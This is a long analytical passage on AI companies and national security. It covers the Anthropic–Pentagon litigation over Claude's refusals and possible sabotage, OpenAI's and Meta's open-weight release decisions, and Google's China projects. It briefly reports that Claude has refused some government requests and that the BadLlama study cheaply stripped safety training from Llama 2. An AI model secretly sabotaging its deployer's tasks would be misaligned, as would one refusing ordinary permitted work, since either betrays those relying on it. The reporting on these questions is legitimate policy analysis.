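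Because the newer law, § 4713, sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against letting judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

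In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and violated § 3252. She rejected only Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and its claims against some agencies that had taken little or no final action. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

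### Honest limits and hidden sabotage

Lin read § 3252 as a law about covert acts such as hacking. Anthropic had told the Pentagon openly what it would not allow, and she saw no reason to suspect that it would secretly damage its own model. She wrote that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary just because it asks awkward questions or "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

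The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) didn't need to find that an adversary was involved, since § 4713 covers "any person". It also read "manipulate" broadly, so that a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks may be manipulating the product so as to "deny" its function. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny reports that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. The two courts therefore reached different results on this point mainly because they were applying statutes with different wording.

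Henderson thought the majority had read the verb "manipulate" out of context. In the statute it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she concluded that it too must mean something deliberately subversive and deceptive. She didn't think Congress had meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements about the law suggest a narrower purpose.

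The majority has a point that "any person" is wider than "an adversary", but its reading of "manipulate" seems to have no clear limit. Every software company decides what its product won't do, and every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. If those choices are enough to create a supply chain risk, the main limit on the law is the Secretary's own judgment about when an exclusion is necessary.

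Henderson's reading also has a drawback. If a supplier announced that it would disable its software in any war it disapproved of, § 4713 might not cover it, because it would be acting openly. The Pentagon could cancel its own contract with the supplier but might still receive the software inside another firm's product. When the government raised this subcontractor problem, Lin answered that Michael's memo hadn't mentioned it and that ordinary purchasing rules appeared to offer ways to deal with it.

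### Whether Claude would refuse an order

The courts differed more sharply over the facts, above all over whether Anthropic's restrictions could stop Claude from working for the government. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that on "more than one occasion" these had prevented the model from doing what government users asked.

Lin discussed one such case, in which the commercial version had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She thought it was weak evidence about Claude Gov, where the two disputed limits were purely contractual.

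Anthropic restricts Claude in several ways, including contract terms, which can't make software refuse a task, and training, which can. It trains its models to follow a written "constitution" of values that includes respect for privacy and political freedom, so a model might hesitate over a surveillance task whatever the contract allowed. The majority was therefore right that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do, and Lin was right that no technical mechanism enforced the two contractual limits. But to conclude that Anthropic's influence created a danger in combat, the majority had to assume that refusals elsewhere made refusals by Claude Gov likely enough to matter. Lin found that the government had never complained about Claude's performance outside the negotiations over its limits.

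Lin and Katsas also disagreed about future versions of Claude. Michael had originally warned that Anthropic might shut down or change Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. By Lin's final ruling, the government had stopped pressing Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with the next version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests every version and decides when to install it. Katsas answered that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", meaning that it will always need the next version and depend on whoever trained it.

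Testing should catch refusals more reliably than hidden sabotage, since officials can give the model the tasks they have in mind and see whether it does them. But no test covers everything. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". In Lin's court, however, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models.

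The two courts gave different accounts of the Maduro raid. The D.C. Circuit described a "dispute" over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in the operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would do what it needed. Lin described only an unexplained question, followed by Amodei's assurance that Anthropic had no objection. If that assurance settled the matter, the Pentagon had little reason left to worry, but the D.C. Circuit majority evidently thought officials could reasonably remain concerned.

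### Speech or a refusal to sign

The courts agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's public statements about AI safety, but disagreed about whether the government had punished the company for making them. According to the D.C. Circuit, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not because it supported more regulation of AI.

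Lin considered a different kind of speech, Amodei's public explanation of why he had refused. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in the post that announced its punishment. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was using the talks for "public relations" and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Because the Pentagon already knew about the limits, Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company.

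The government weakened its case by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what contract it signed. Lin took this as an admission that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company from sanctions. She may be reading too much into a lawyer's argument, because Michael was still trying to close a deal on March 4 and would presumably have welcomed Anthropic's agreement. Her other explanation, that officials were pursuing a contract in private while punishing Anthropic in public, is more convincing.

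The rulings may differ partly because the courts reviewed different actions. Anthropic's refusal to sign is a good explanation for why the Pentagon stopped wanting Claude, but not for why the housing-finance regulator had to give it up too. Lin reviewed Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower § 4713 designation, for which a contract dispute is a more plausible motive. Even so, the main support for that designation was also Michael's memo, which included complaints about the press.

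Lin also asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop a company from criticising the president. The lawyer wouldn't give a yes or no answer.

### Notice and the "clean break"

Anthropic learned the government's reasons only after it had sued. Lin thought this mattered because Michael's main fear, that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, was a mistake the company could have corrected in a short reply. She found no emergency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond, and noted that the government had kept working with the company. In April, White House officials discussed cooperation on Mythos, Anthropic's new model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began to use it. The talks are hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic as a "hostile party", though officials could reasonably trust a model to find software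 flaws and still not want it near weapons.

In the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic argued that the Pentagon had claimed urgency to skip the warning that § 4713 requires. The majority held that any error was harmless. It reasoned that an earlier chance to object would have changed nothing, because the Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on March 19, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on June 3. The majority may well be right that Hegseth would not have changed his mind, but his February 27 post had ended with "This decision is final", and a supplier gets little from a chance to persuade an official who has already said that in public.

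The D.C. Circuit had taken a stricter position a month earlier, in a case brought by Hesai Technology, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". Lin noted that the court required the government to give notice before acting unless it could show a specific need for speed, and refused to assume that an earlier reply would have made no difference.

The courts disagreed just as sharply about milder measures. Lin found no evidence that the Pentagon had considered any, although Hegseth had declared that none would suffice. She also found that the wrong official had assessed the risk. The Pentagon's rules assign that job to its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael did it while he was negotiating with the company. Katsas reasoned that once Hegseth had identified a risk, he could choose "a clean break" over a slow and costly study of how each contractor used Claude. This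 is a reasonable response to the idea of sorting safe uses from unsafe ones, but a weaker response to Amodei's offer to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The appeals

With both rulings in force, civilian agencies may buy from Anthropic, and defence contractors may deal with it but can't use Claude in Pentagon work. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

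The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, but the other judges also have the panel's split and its contrast with the Hesai decision to resolve.

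The government had already appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. WIRED, which Bot Mutiny cites, expected the litigation over both rulings to last for years.

### Costs and allies

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of sanctions would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. Anthropic made these forecasts to win a court order, which then prevented much of the loss. The damage already done was smaller. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the relationship, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

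In response, the government cited reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the sanctions. The growth does suggest that private customers did not leave the company once the threat to their own government business had eased.

Contractors still have a reason to avoid Claude. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The D.C. Circuit's decision doesn't require them to stop, but a contractor may find it easier to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that none of its Pentagon work involves Claude. Anthropic would then lose some of the civilian business that Lin's ruling protects.

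Anthropic's support extended beyond the customers who had sent Claude to the top of Apple's app chart. In the D.C. Circuit, fifteen outside briefs backed the company and one backed the government. Anthropic's supporters included employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, retired military officers, civil-liberties groups, Catholic theologians and technology trade associations.

Former defense secretary Leon Panetta, former security officials and Catholic theologians later asked the full court to rehear the case. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* summarises their argument that Anthropic's position helps national security by strengthening America's lead in AI. Their support could help persuade judges, but it doesn't make up for the loss of a customer.

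### What another company could refuse

Under Lin's ruling, a company can keep a limit and explain it in public, and the Pentagon can lawfully respond only by taking its business elsewhere. Lin stressed that the department remained free to choose its suppliers and end contracts by lawful means. A company might therefore still lose every military sale over a limit, but not its civilian customers or its reputation as a loyal American firm.

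Thayer (2026), a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, wrote the one brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, he agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it riskier for a company to refuse the Pentagon's demands. The Pentagon can exclude the company from other contractors' products as well as from direct sales, and the company's good motives are no defence. Henderson described the choice facing whichever firm replaced Anthropic: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warned of new uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic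 Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

Filters and trained refusals are what the majority described as manipulation. A limit that exists only on paper is less able to "deny" the Pentagon anything, so the majority's reasoning might lead a company that wants legal protection to choose the kind of limit that protects the public least. OpenAI's assurances about its own Pentagon deal depend on these technical limits. The company is in little danger while the Pentagon is content with the contract, but the Pentagon could use the same reasoning against it if they fell out.

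Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the decision could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Negotiating privately might get some of them better terms, but it would also make it harder for employees and the public to find out which limits a company had given up.

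## OpenAI and Meta: changing reasons for releasing or withholding models

The limits that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over depend on a company controlling who gets its model. A company gives up most of that control when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can run and alter the model without the company's involvement. Developers call such a model open-weight, or more loosely "open source". OpenAI and Meta have each changed their policies on publishing weights, and their executives have cited security as a reason both to withhold models and to release them.

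### OpenAI's move away from openness, 2015 to 2023

When OpenAI's founders announced their non-profit laboratory in December 2015, they promised to encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and to share any patents with the world (announcement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). Elon Musk, one of the founders, argued that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group could dominate the rest (quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*). The founders qualified their commitment to openness, saying they wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely" (MIT Technology Review, *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, 2015).

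In private, OpenAI's founders were less committed to openness. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, because an unscrupulous group with enough hardware could use its published work to build something unsafe. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and that sharing everything in the meantime would help with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, after Musk sued the company. The emails show that openness was partly a hiring tactic, and that Sutskever had a safety reason for ending it years before OpenAI had a product to sell.

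OpenAI made this plan public in April 2018, in the Charter that sets out its mission. It wrote that it still published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". It planned to share more work on safety, policy and standards instead. The programmer Simon Willison compared the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings and found that in 2018 the company also deleted a sentence about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities".

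"Security" in the Charter did not mean beating China. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, attached the Charter to his testimony to a House subcommittee that month. In the testimony, Clark (2018) recommended policies that would let the United States lead AI development and so coordinate the world's response to AI. OpenAI was already telling Congress that American leadership mattered, but it did not give that as a reason to publish less.

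#### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first acted on the Charter's forecast on February 14, 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text by predicting one word after another. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI published a paper and a small version but withheld the rest, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse.

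OpenAI then tried what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and checking for misuse between releases. The February version had 124 million parameters. OpenAI released one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on November 5.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) describes the results. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave text from the version half its size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model (train it further on their own material) to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's output about 95 percent of the time, which OpenAI considered too unreliable to use alone.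 Yet OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

Many people concluded that the original fears were exaggerated. They may be right, but the evidence is weak either way because successful fake text is hard to notice. In August, two Brown University students published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2, which they estimated had cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI's caution had therefore delayed public access to a model of this kind by roughly six months.

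#### GPT-3, GPT-4 and the cost of openness

In 2019, before releasing the full GPT-2, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for larger models, with an initial $1 billion from Microsoft, according to The Fletcher School. In June 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3 through an API instead of releasing the weights. The first reason it gave was to fund its research. It also said that few customers could run such a large model themselves, and that it could cut off anyone who misused the API. That September it licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft.

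When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also stopped publishing the science behind its models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* omitted the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Sutskever told The Verge, "Flat out, we were wrong," about OpenAI's earlier openness. He said safety was not yet as important a reason for withholding details as competition, but he expected that to change.

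His ranking of the two reasons is believable, because a rival laboratory could learn a good deal from the number of parameters in GPT-4, while a scammer could do nothing with it. Hiding such details can also be defended on safety grounds, since they might help careless or hostile developers catch up, but OpenAI would keep exactly the same details secret for commercial reasons. The secrecy also made it harder for outside researchers to study the model's flaws.

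### gpt-oss and "democratic values"

OpenAI published no new open-weight language model for more than five years after GPT-2. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled the industry with its open R1 model, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open release. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that open release wasn't OpenAI's highest priority. In March OpenAI announced that it would publish an open-weight model, then delayed it twice, the second time for more safety tests.

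On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger model could run on a single data-centre chip and came close to o4-mini, a small model OpenAI was then selling, on the company's main reasoning tests. Altman said he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values".

In 2024 Altman had cited the contest with authoritarian states to argue for tighter security and export controls. He was now citing it to justify giving a model away. The two positions can be consistent. Developers around the world will build on whichever open models are best, and if those are Chinese, China will gain influence over their software and perhaps over which topics it will discuss. On this view, the United States should keep its most powerful technology from its rivals and spread the rest as widely as it can.

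But it is hard to make a model keep to democratic values when anyone can retrain its weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what the model is used for, and the short usage policy that came with it asked users only to obey the law. A Chinese army laboratory could use the model as freely as a school in Ohio. OpenAI still prohibited customers of its paid services from developing weapons, since it could monitor how they used its models. Having stricter rules for those customers was realistic about enforcement, but it meant that OpenAI was offering everyone else "any lawful use" six months before it accepted similar words from the Pentagon.

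OpenAI took more care over the dangers of gpt-oss. Its researchers trained the model to be as good as possible at biological and hacking tasks, to imitate what a determined attacker would do with the weights. Even then, it stayed below OpenAI's "High" capability level and did little to advance on what other open models could already do in biology. This was a much better test than waiting to see whether people misused GPT-2, because it measured the worst case while OpenAI could still decide not to release the model.

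Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a much stronger model, and kept its weights private. In new principles published in April 2026, the company imagined periods when it would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". According to ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years*, this allows OpenAI to restrict access for safety or security.

### Llama, China's army and the defence exception

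Meta, by contrast, launched its Llama family of models in February 2023 and soon became the most prominent American defender of open release. But users had to accept a list of prohibited uses. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and anything covered by American arms-export rules. This was about as broad as the military ban OpenAI deleted in January 2024.

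Meta had almost no way to enforce its rules for using Llama. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that once someone downloads a Llama model, Meta cannot see the inputs or outputs. Meta could sue a user who broke the rules, but only if it found out and a court had jurisdiction. It could not rely on a filter on its own servers, because the model didn't run there. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests also offered little protection. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues undid that training in a Llama 2 model for less than $200.

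#### Zuckerberg's argument of July 2024

In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter published with Llama 3.1 on July 23, 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected calls for American companies to close their models to keep them from China. He thought this would fail because America's adversaries were good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies could not stop a determined thief. He also thought it would leave the best models with a few big companies and hostile governments, and universities and small firms without access. He preferred a strong open ecosystem in which American companies helped their own government use each advance first.

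Zuckerberg was probably right that the companies' security was poor. But stealing a model takes effort and can fail, and the thief might keep the model within a single agency. Publishing it makes it freely available to every company and army in the world on the same day. If China will get any model that an American company builds, his argument also justifies publishing a very dangerous one. Zuckerberg did not accept that conclusion, having told an interviewer that April that Meta would keep a model closed if releasing it became irresponsible.

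The letter also made a business case. Time traced Zuckerberg's commitment to his long struggle with Apple, which controls what Meta can build for the iPhone and takes a share of its revenue from apps. If Llama became the industry standard, no rival could put Meta in that position again. Zuckerberg also pointed out that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so publishing Llama did not undercut its revenue as publishing a model would for a company like OpenAI.

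#### ChatBIT

On November 1, 2024, Pomfret and Pang of Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted Llama for military use. Six researchers from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research institute, had described the work in a paper that June. They fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters to gather and process intelligence and answer questions for military decisions, and called the result ChatBIT. They wrote that it was roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or say whether anyone had put it into service.

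Meta replied that any use by China's army was unauthorised and broke its policy. It said the role of "a single, and outdated" model was irrelevant given how much China was investing in AI. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's AI research, noted that the Chinese researchers had used about 100,000 military dialogue records, a tiny amount by industry standards.

ChatBIT is therefore weak evidence that Llama strengthened China's army, but much stronger evidence that Meta's ban didn't stop people who were willing to ignore it. The original Llama leaked online within about a week of its launch, when Meta was still sharing it only with approved researchers, so the Chinese team would not have needed to ask Meta for it. Zuckerberg could reply that the leak proved his argument against trying to keep models from China, though Meta had made this leak easy by sharing the weights with outside researchers.

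#### American soldiers and their allies

Three days after the Reuters story, Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that American defence and national-security agencies could use Llama, as could contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI. He argued that it was in the interest of America and the wider democratic world for American open models to "excel and succeed over models from China and elsewhere". Meta offered the same access to agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and the institutions of NATO and the European Union.

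The story about ChatBIT was probably not the reason for the exception, since Meta could hardly have arranged deals with more than a dozen contractors over a weekend. But it did expose a problem with the old rule. The ban kept American agencies and large contractors, whose lawyers read licences, from using a model that the Chinese army could use anyway. That is a good reason to let one's own government use the model, but it does not show that Meta should have opened Llama to combat as well as to logistics. Clegg did not try to distinguish between the two in the announcement. He left it to governments to use the model responsibly, lawfully and in keeping with their own policies.

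Military projects using Llama soon followed. Scale AI advertised Defense Llama, a version of the model for planning military operations, with a sample answer about which bombs to use on a building. Weapons experts told The Intercept that the advice was worthless. In May 2025, Meta and Anduril announced that they would build headsets for American soldiers, using Llama and other technology.

Like Anthropic, Meta kept its general rule but made exceptions for governments. The Llama 3 policy still bans military use, but Meta invites government agencies and their partners to request permission for prohibited uses case by case. The public can't see which requests it has granted. Anthropic tried to keep some limits on what its government customers did, while Meta announced none.

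### Open models as a national goal

On July 23, 2025, a year after Zuckerberg's letter, the Trump administration adopted much of his reasoning. In *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House wrote that America needed "leading open models founded on American values". It expected open models to become global standards in parts of business and academic research, and concluded that they had "geostrategic value". If start-ups and universities around the world build on American models, the United States gains influence that it can't get by withholding its best technology.

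President Biden's Commerce Department had considered the same question a year earlier. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government watch for dangers. The Trump plan went further by promoting open models, but its measures were fairly gentle. It proposed easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and help for small businesses adopting open models. It left the decision about whether to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer".

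OpenAI had promised gpt-oss in March, before the White House called for American open models in its plan. The plan therefore did not cause the release, although it gave Altman a receptive audience in August. It had even less effect on Meta. One week after the plan was published, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would be more selective about releasing open models.

Results were generally slow to come. In September 2026, Williams (2026) warned in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that America's bet on the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. A month later, the researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without two American releases that week, one of them from Meta, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have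 been better than the best Western one.

### Meta's retreat and partial return

Zuckerberg's letter of July 30, 2025, was about "personal superintelligence", his name for very capable AI that would serve individuals. He still wanted to share its benefits widely, but he warned of new safety concerns and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* treated this phrase as a significant shift. A year earlier, he had called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" (Fortune, 2025).

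On a call with investors that day, he gave a second reason. Some models were so large that few outsiders could run them, and he wondered whether publishing them was "really just primarily helping competitors". In 2024 he had said publicly that giving Llama away did not hurt Meta.

Meta's position had worsened in the meantime. Critics accused it of letting test answers into the training data for Llama 4, released in April 2025, according to *Life After Llama*. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer, and began hiring researchers on packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. After spending so much to catch up, Meta had more to lose by publishing the resulting models.

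Meta released Muse Spark, the first product of its reorganised laboratory, in April 2026 without its weights. Fortune (2026) noted that only selected partners had API access, which made it more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

#### The August 2026 essay

Meta partly kept that promise. On August 10 it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model, and said it would open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced. Zuckerberg explained the change in a 6,500-word essay. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) described the essay as part of a coordinated media blitz. Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models had to become the best in the world. He also warned in the essay, excerpted in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), that delaying American releases "even by a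 month" could let foreign models get ahead. He told Axios that he worried more about centralisation than about the specific dangers others discussed.

The essay came out during a dispute over distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The American Conservative reported that Trump administration officials had said they had evidence that Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, had covertly distilled American models, and that the Treasury secretary had warned of sanctions. OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied for government help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Zuckerberg opposed restricting foreign open models and instead wanted Washington to relax the rules on training data and distillation for American companies, because "foreign labs currently hold several advantages", as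 WDEZ quoted him.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all said they wanted America to stay ahead of China, and each asked for the policy that suited its business. OpenAI and Anthropic had the strongest models, so they had the most to lose from copying. Meta was behind them and would benefit from looser rules on learning from other people's models and data.

Zuckerberg also promised to let Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models. That could slow a reckless release, but he controls a majority of the shareholder votes that elect those directors, so they would find it hard to resist him for long.

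#### What Meta releases now

Meta announced its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on October 12, 2026, and kept them closed. Three days later it published Muse Spark Open, which it called the most capable American open-weight model so far.

| Model | How people get it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models | Download the weights | Meta's own licence and use policy, with case-by-case exceptions for governments and others |
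| Muse Glimmer (August 2026, 30 billion parameters) | Download the weights | Apache 2.0, which does not restrict the purpose |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026, 816 billion parameters) | Download the weights or use another company's servers | A new Muse licence that bans military and critical-infrastructure uses |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full (October 2026) | Meta's API | Closed weights |

The new licence is free for many developers, but companies above a revenue threshold must make a separate deal with Meta. In *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, Riley (2026) says this applies to firms that sell the model as a hosted service and have passed $20 million in revenue over 12 months. Lambert puts the threshold at $20 million a month. He also criticises the licence for covering the model's outputs and any models that developers derive from it. He expects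 many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

Meta's newest licence still bans military use, two years after the company invited American armed forces to use Llama. The licence for Glimmer, another of Meta's open models, has no such ban.

Before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta gave it extra safety training because outsiders would run it without the filters on Meta's own services. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model met the company's thresholds for release and showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". The extra training should discourage casual misuse, but a skilled user can try to remove it, as Gade's team did with Llama 2.

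Wang said Meta generally does not publish its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). He also said he expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and that it would be good if foreigners adopted the principles behind it. Zuckerberg had presented Chinese access in 2024 as something America couldn't prevent, but by 2026 Wang was counting it as a benefit. Kitson contrasts Meta's decision to keep Wonder closed with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

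### Security or commercial position?

A company's best model is usually both the most dangerous to publish and the most valuable to sell, so security and profit are often both reasons not to publish it. Cases where the two conflict are more useful for understanding a company's reasons.

GPT-2 is the best case for security as the real reason for withholding a model. OpenAI had no product built on it, and published the full model after looking for misuse and finding little. If OpenAI had wanted to protect future profits, it would have kept the full model private, especially after creating its for-profit arm. Sutskever's email shows that the worry about publishing was real and already three years old when OpenAI announced GPT-2. Some critics thought the warnings were a publicity stunt, and they did bring publicity.

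In July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1, which it ranked alongside the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which kept theirs closed. The models posed roughly similar dangers, so danger alone can't explain why the companies chose differently. Their sources of income can, since OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to their models and Meta sold advertising. Zuckerberg may simply have judged the risks differently, but he became more cautious about release just as Meta began to spend heavily on models it might sell.

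Meta's reasons for withholding and then releasing Muse Spark are less clear. It kept the model closed in April 2026 and released an open version in October, three days after launching a better model. The timing is consistent with a commercial motive, since Meta had less to lose by giving away a model it had already surpassed. But the risk of publishing it had also fallen, because Chinese laboratories had by then released open models that were better at coding, and a determined criminal could use those. When Muse Spark 1.3 launched in September, Meta would not say whether it would open that version (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Its eventual choice may help show whether commercial interest or safety better explains its decisions, particularly if the model is safe enough to publish but still earns money.

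The licences also suggest commercial motives. The fee in the Muse licence depends on how much a customer earns, whereas a rule meant to prevent harm would depend on what the customer does with the model, as the military ban does. For Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta also forbade people to use the models' outputs to train other AI models, which protected it from competitors. It dropped this rule with Llama 3.1, when it was trying to make Llama the industry standard.

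Commercial position predicts what the two companies released after 2019 better than security does. OpenAI stopped publishing its models as it began to sell access to them, then published a weaker one when free Chinese models threatened to become the default. Meta published its best models while it wasn't selling models, and stopped when it wanted to sell them. The race with China predicts very little by itself, because both companies have used it to defend opposite policies.

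National-security framing helps explain who received exceptions to Meta's ban on military use of Llama. If Meta had cared only about spreading its software, it would have had no reason to limit the exceptions to the United States and its allies. Meta also charged nothing for Llama, so it had little direct revenue to gain from opening it to the Pentagon. It was, however, fighting a federal antitrust suit and had reason to seek goodwill in Washington.

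## China: chip export controls and refusing Chinese customers

In December 2017, six months before it published its AI principles, Google announced an AI research centre in Beijing. Fei-Fei Li, one of its chief scientists, said that "AI and its benefits have no borders" (McFarland, *Google opens artificial intelligence lab in China*, 2017). Google closed the centre two years later. It has since added a note to Li's announcement, *Opening the Google AI China Center* (2017), saying that it does no AI research in China.

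Google was also building Dragonfly, a censored search engine for the Chinese market. The digital-rights group Access Now (2018) cited media reports that a prototype blocked searches for "human rights", "student protest" and "Nobel Prize". In November 2018, a few months after the Maven protest, hundreds of Google employees signed an open letter against the project (Google employees, 2018). They warned that Chinese law would give the government ready access to users' data, and that Dragonfly would make it harder for Google to refuse other governments. They said their opposition was "not about China" and that they objected to technology that helped the powerful oppress the vulnerable anywhere.

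In July 2019 a Google vice president told a Senate committee that the company had terminated Dragonfly. By then, TechNode (2019) reported, critics were also attacking Google for pursuing business in China while letting US government contracts lapse, and President Trump had promised to investigate its "treasonous" links to the country. Employees who opposed Dragonfly were concerned about its effect on users and would have objected to a similar tool for a democracy, whereas these critics were concerned about which country Google was helping. American AI companies that later turned away Chinese customers mostly gave reasons like the critics'.

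### How the chip controls work

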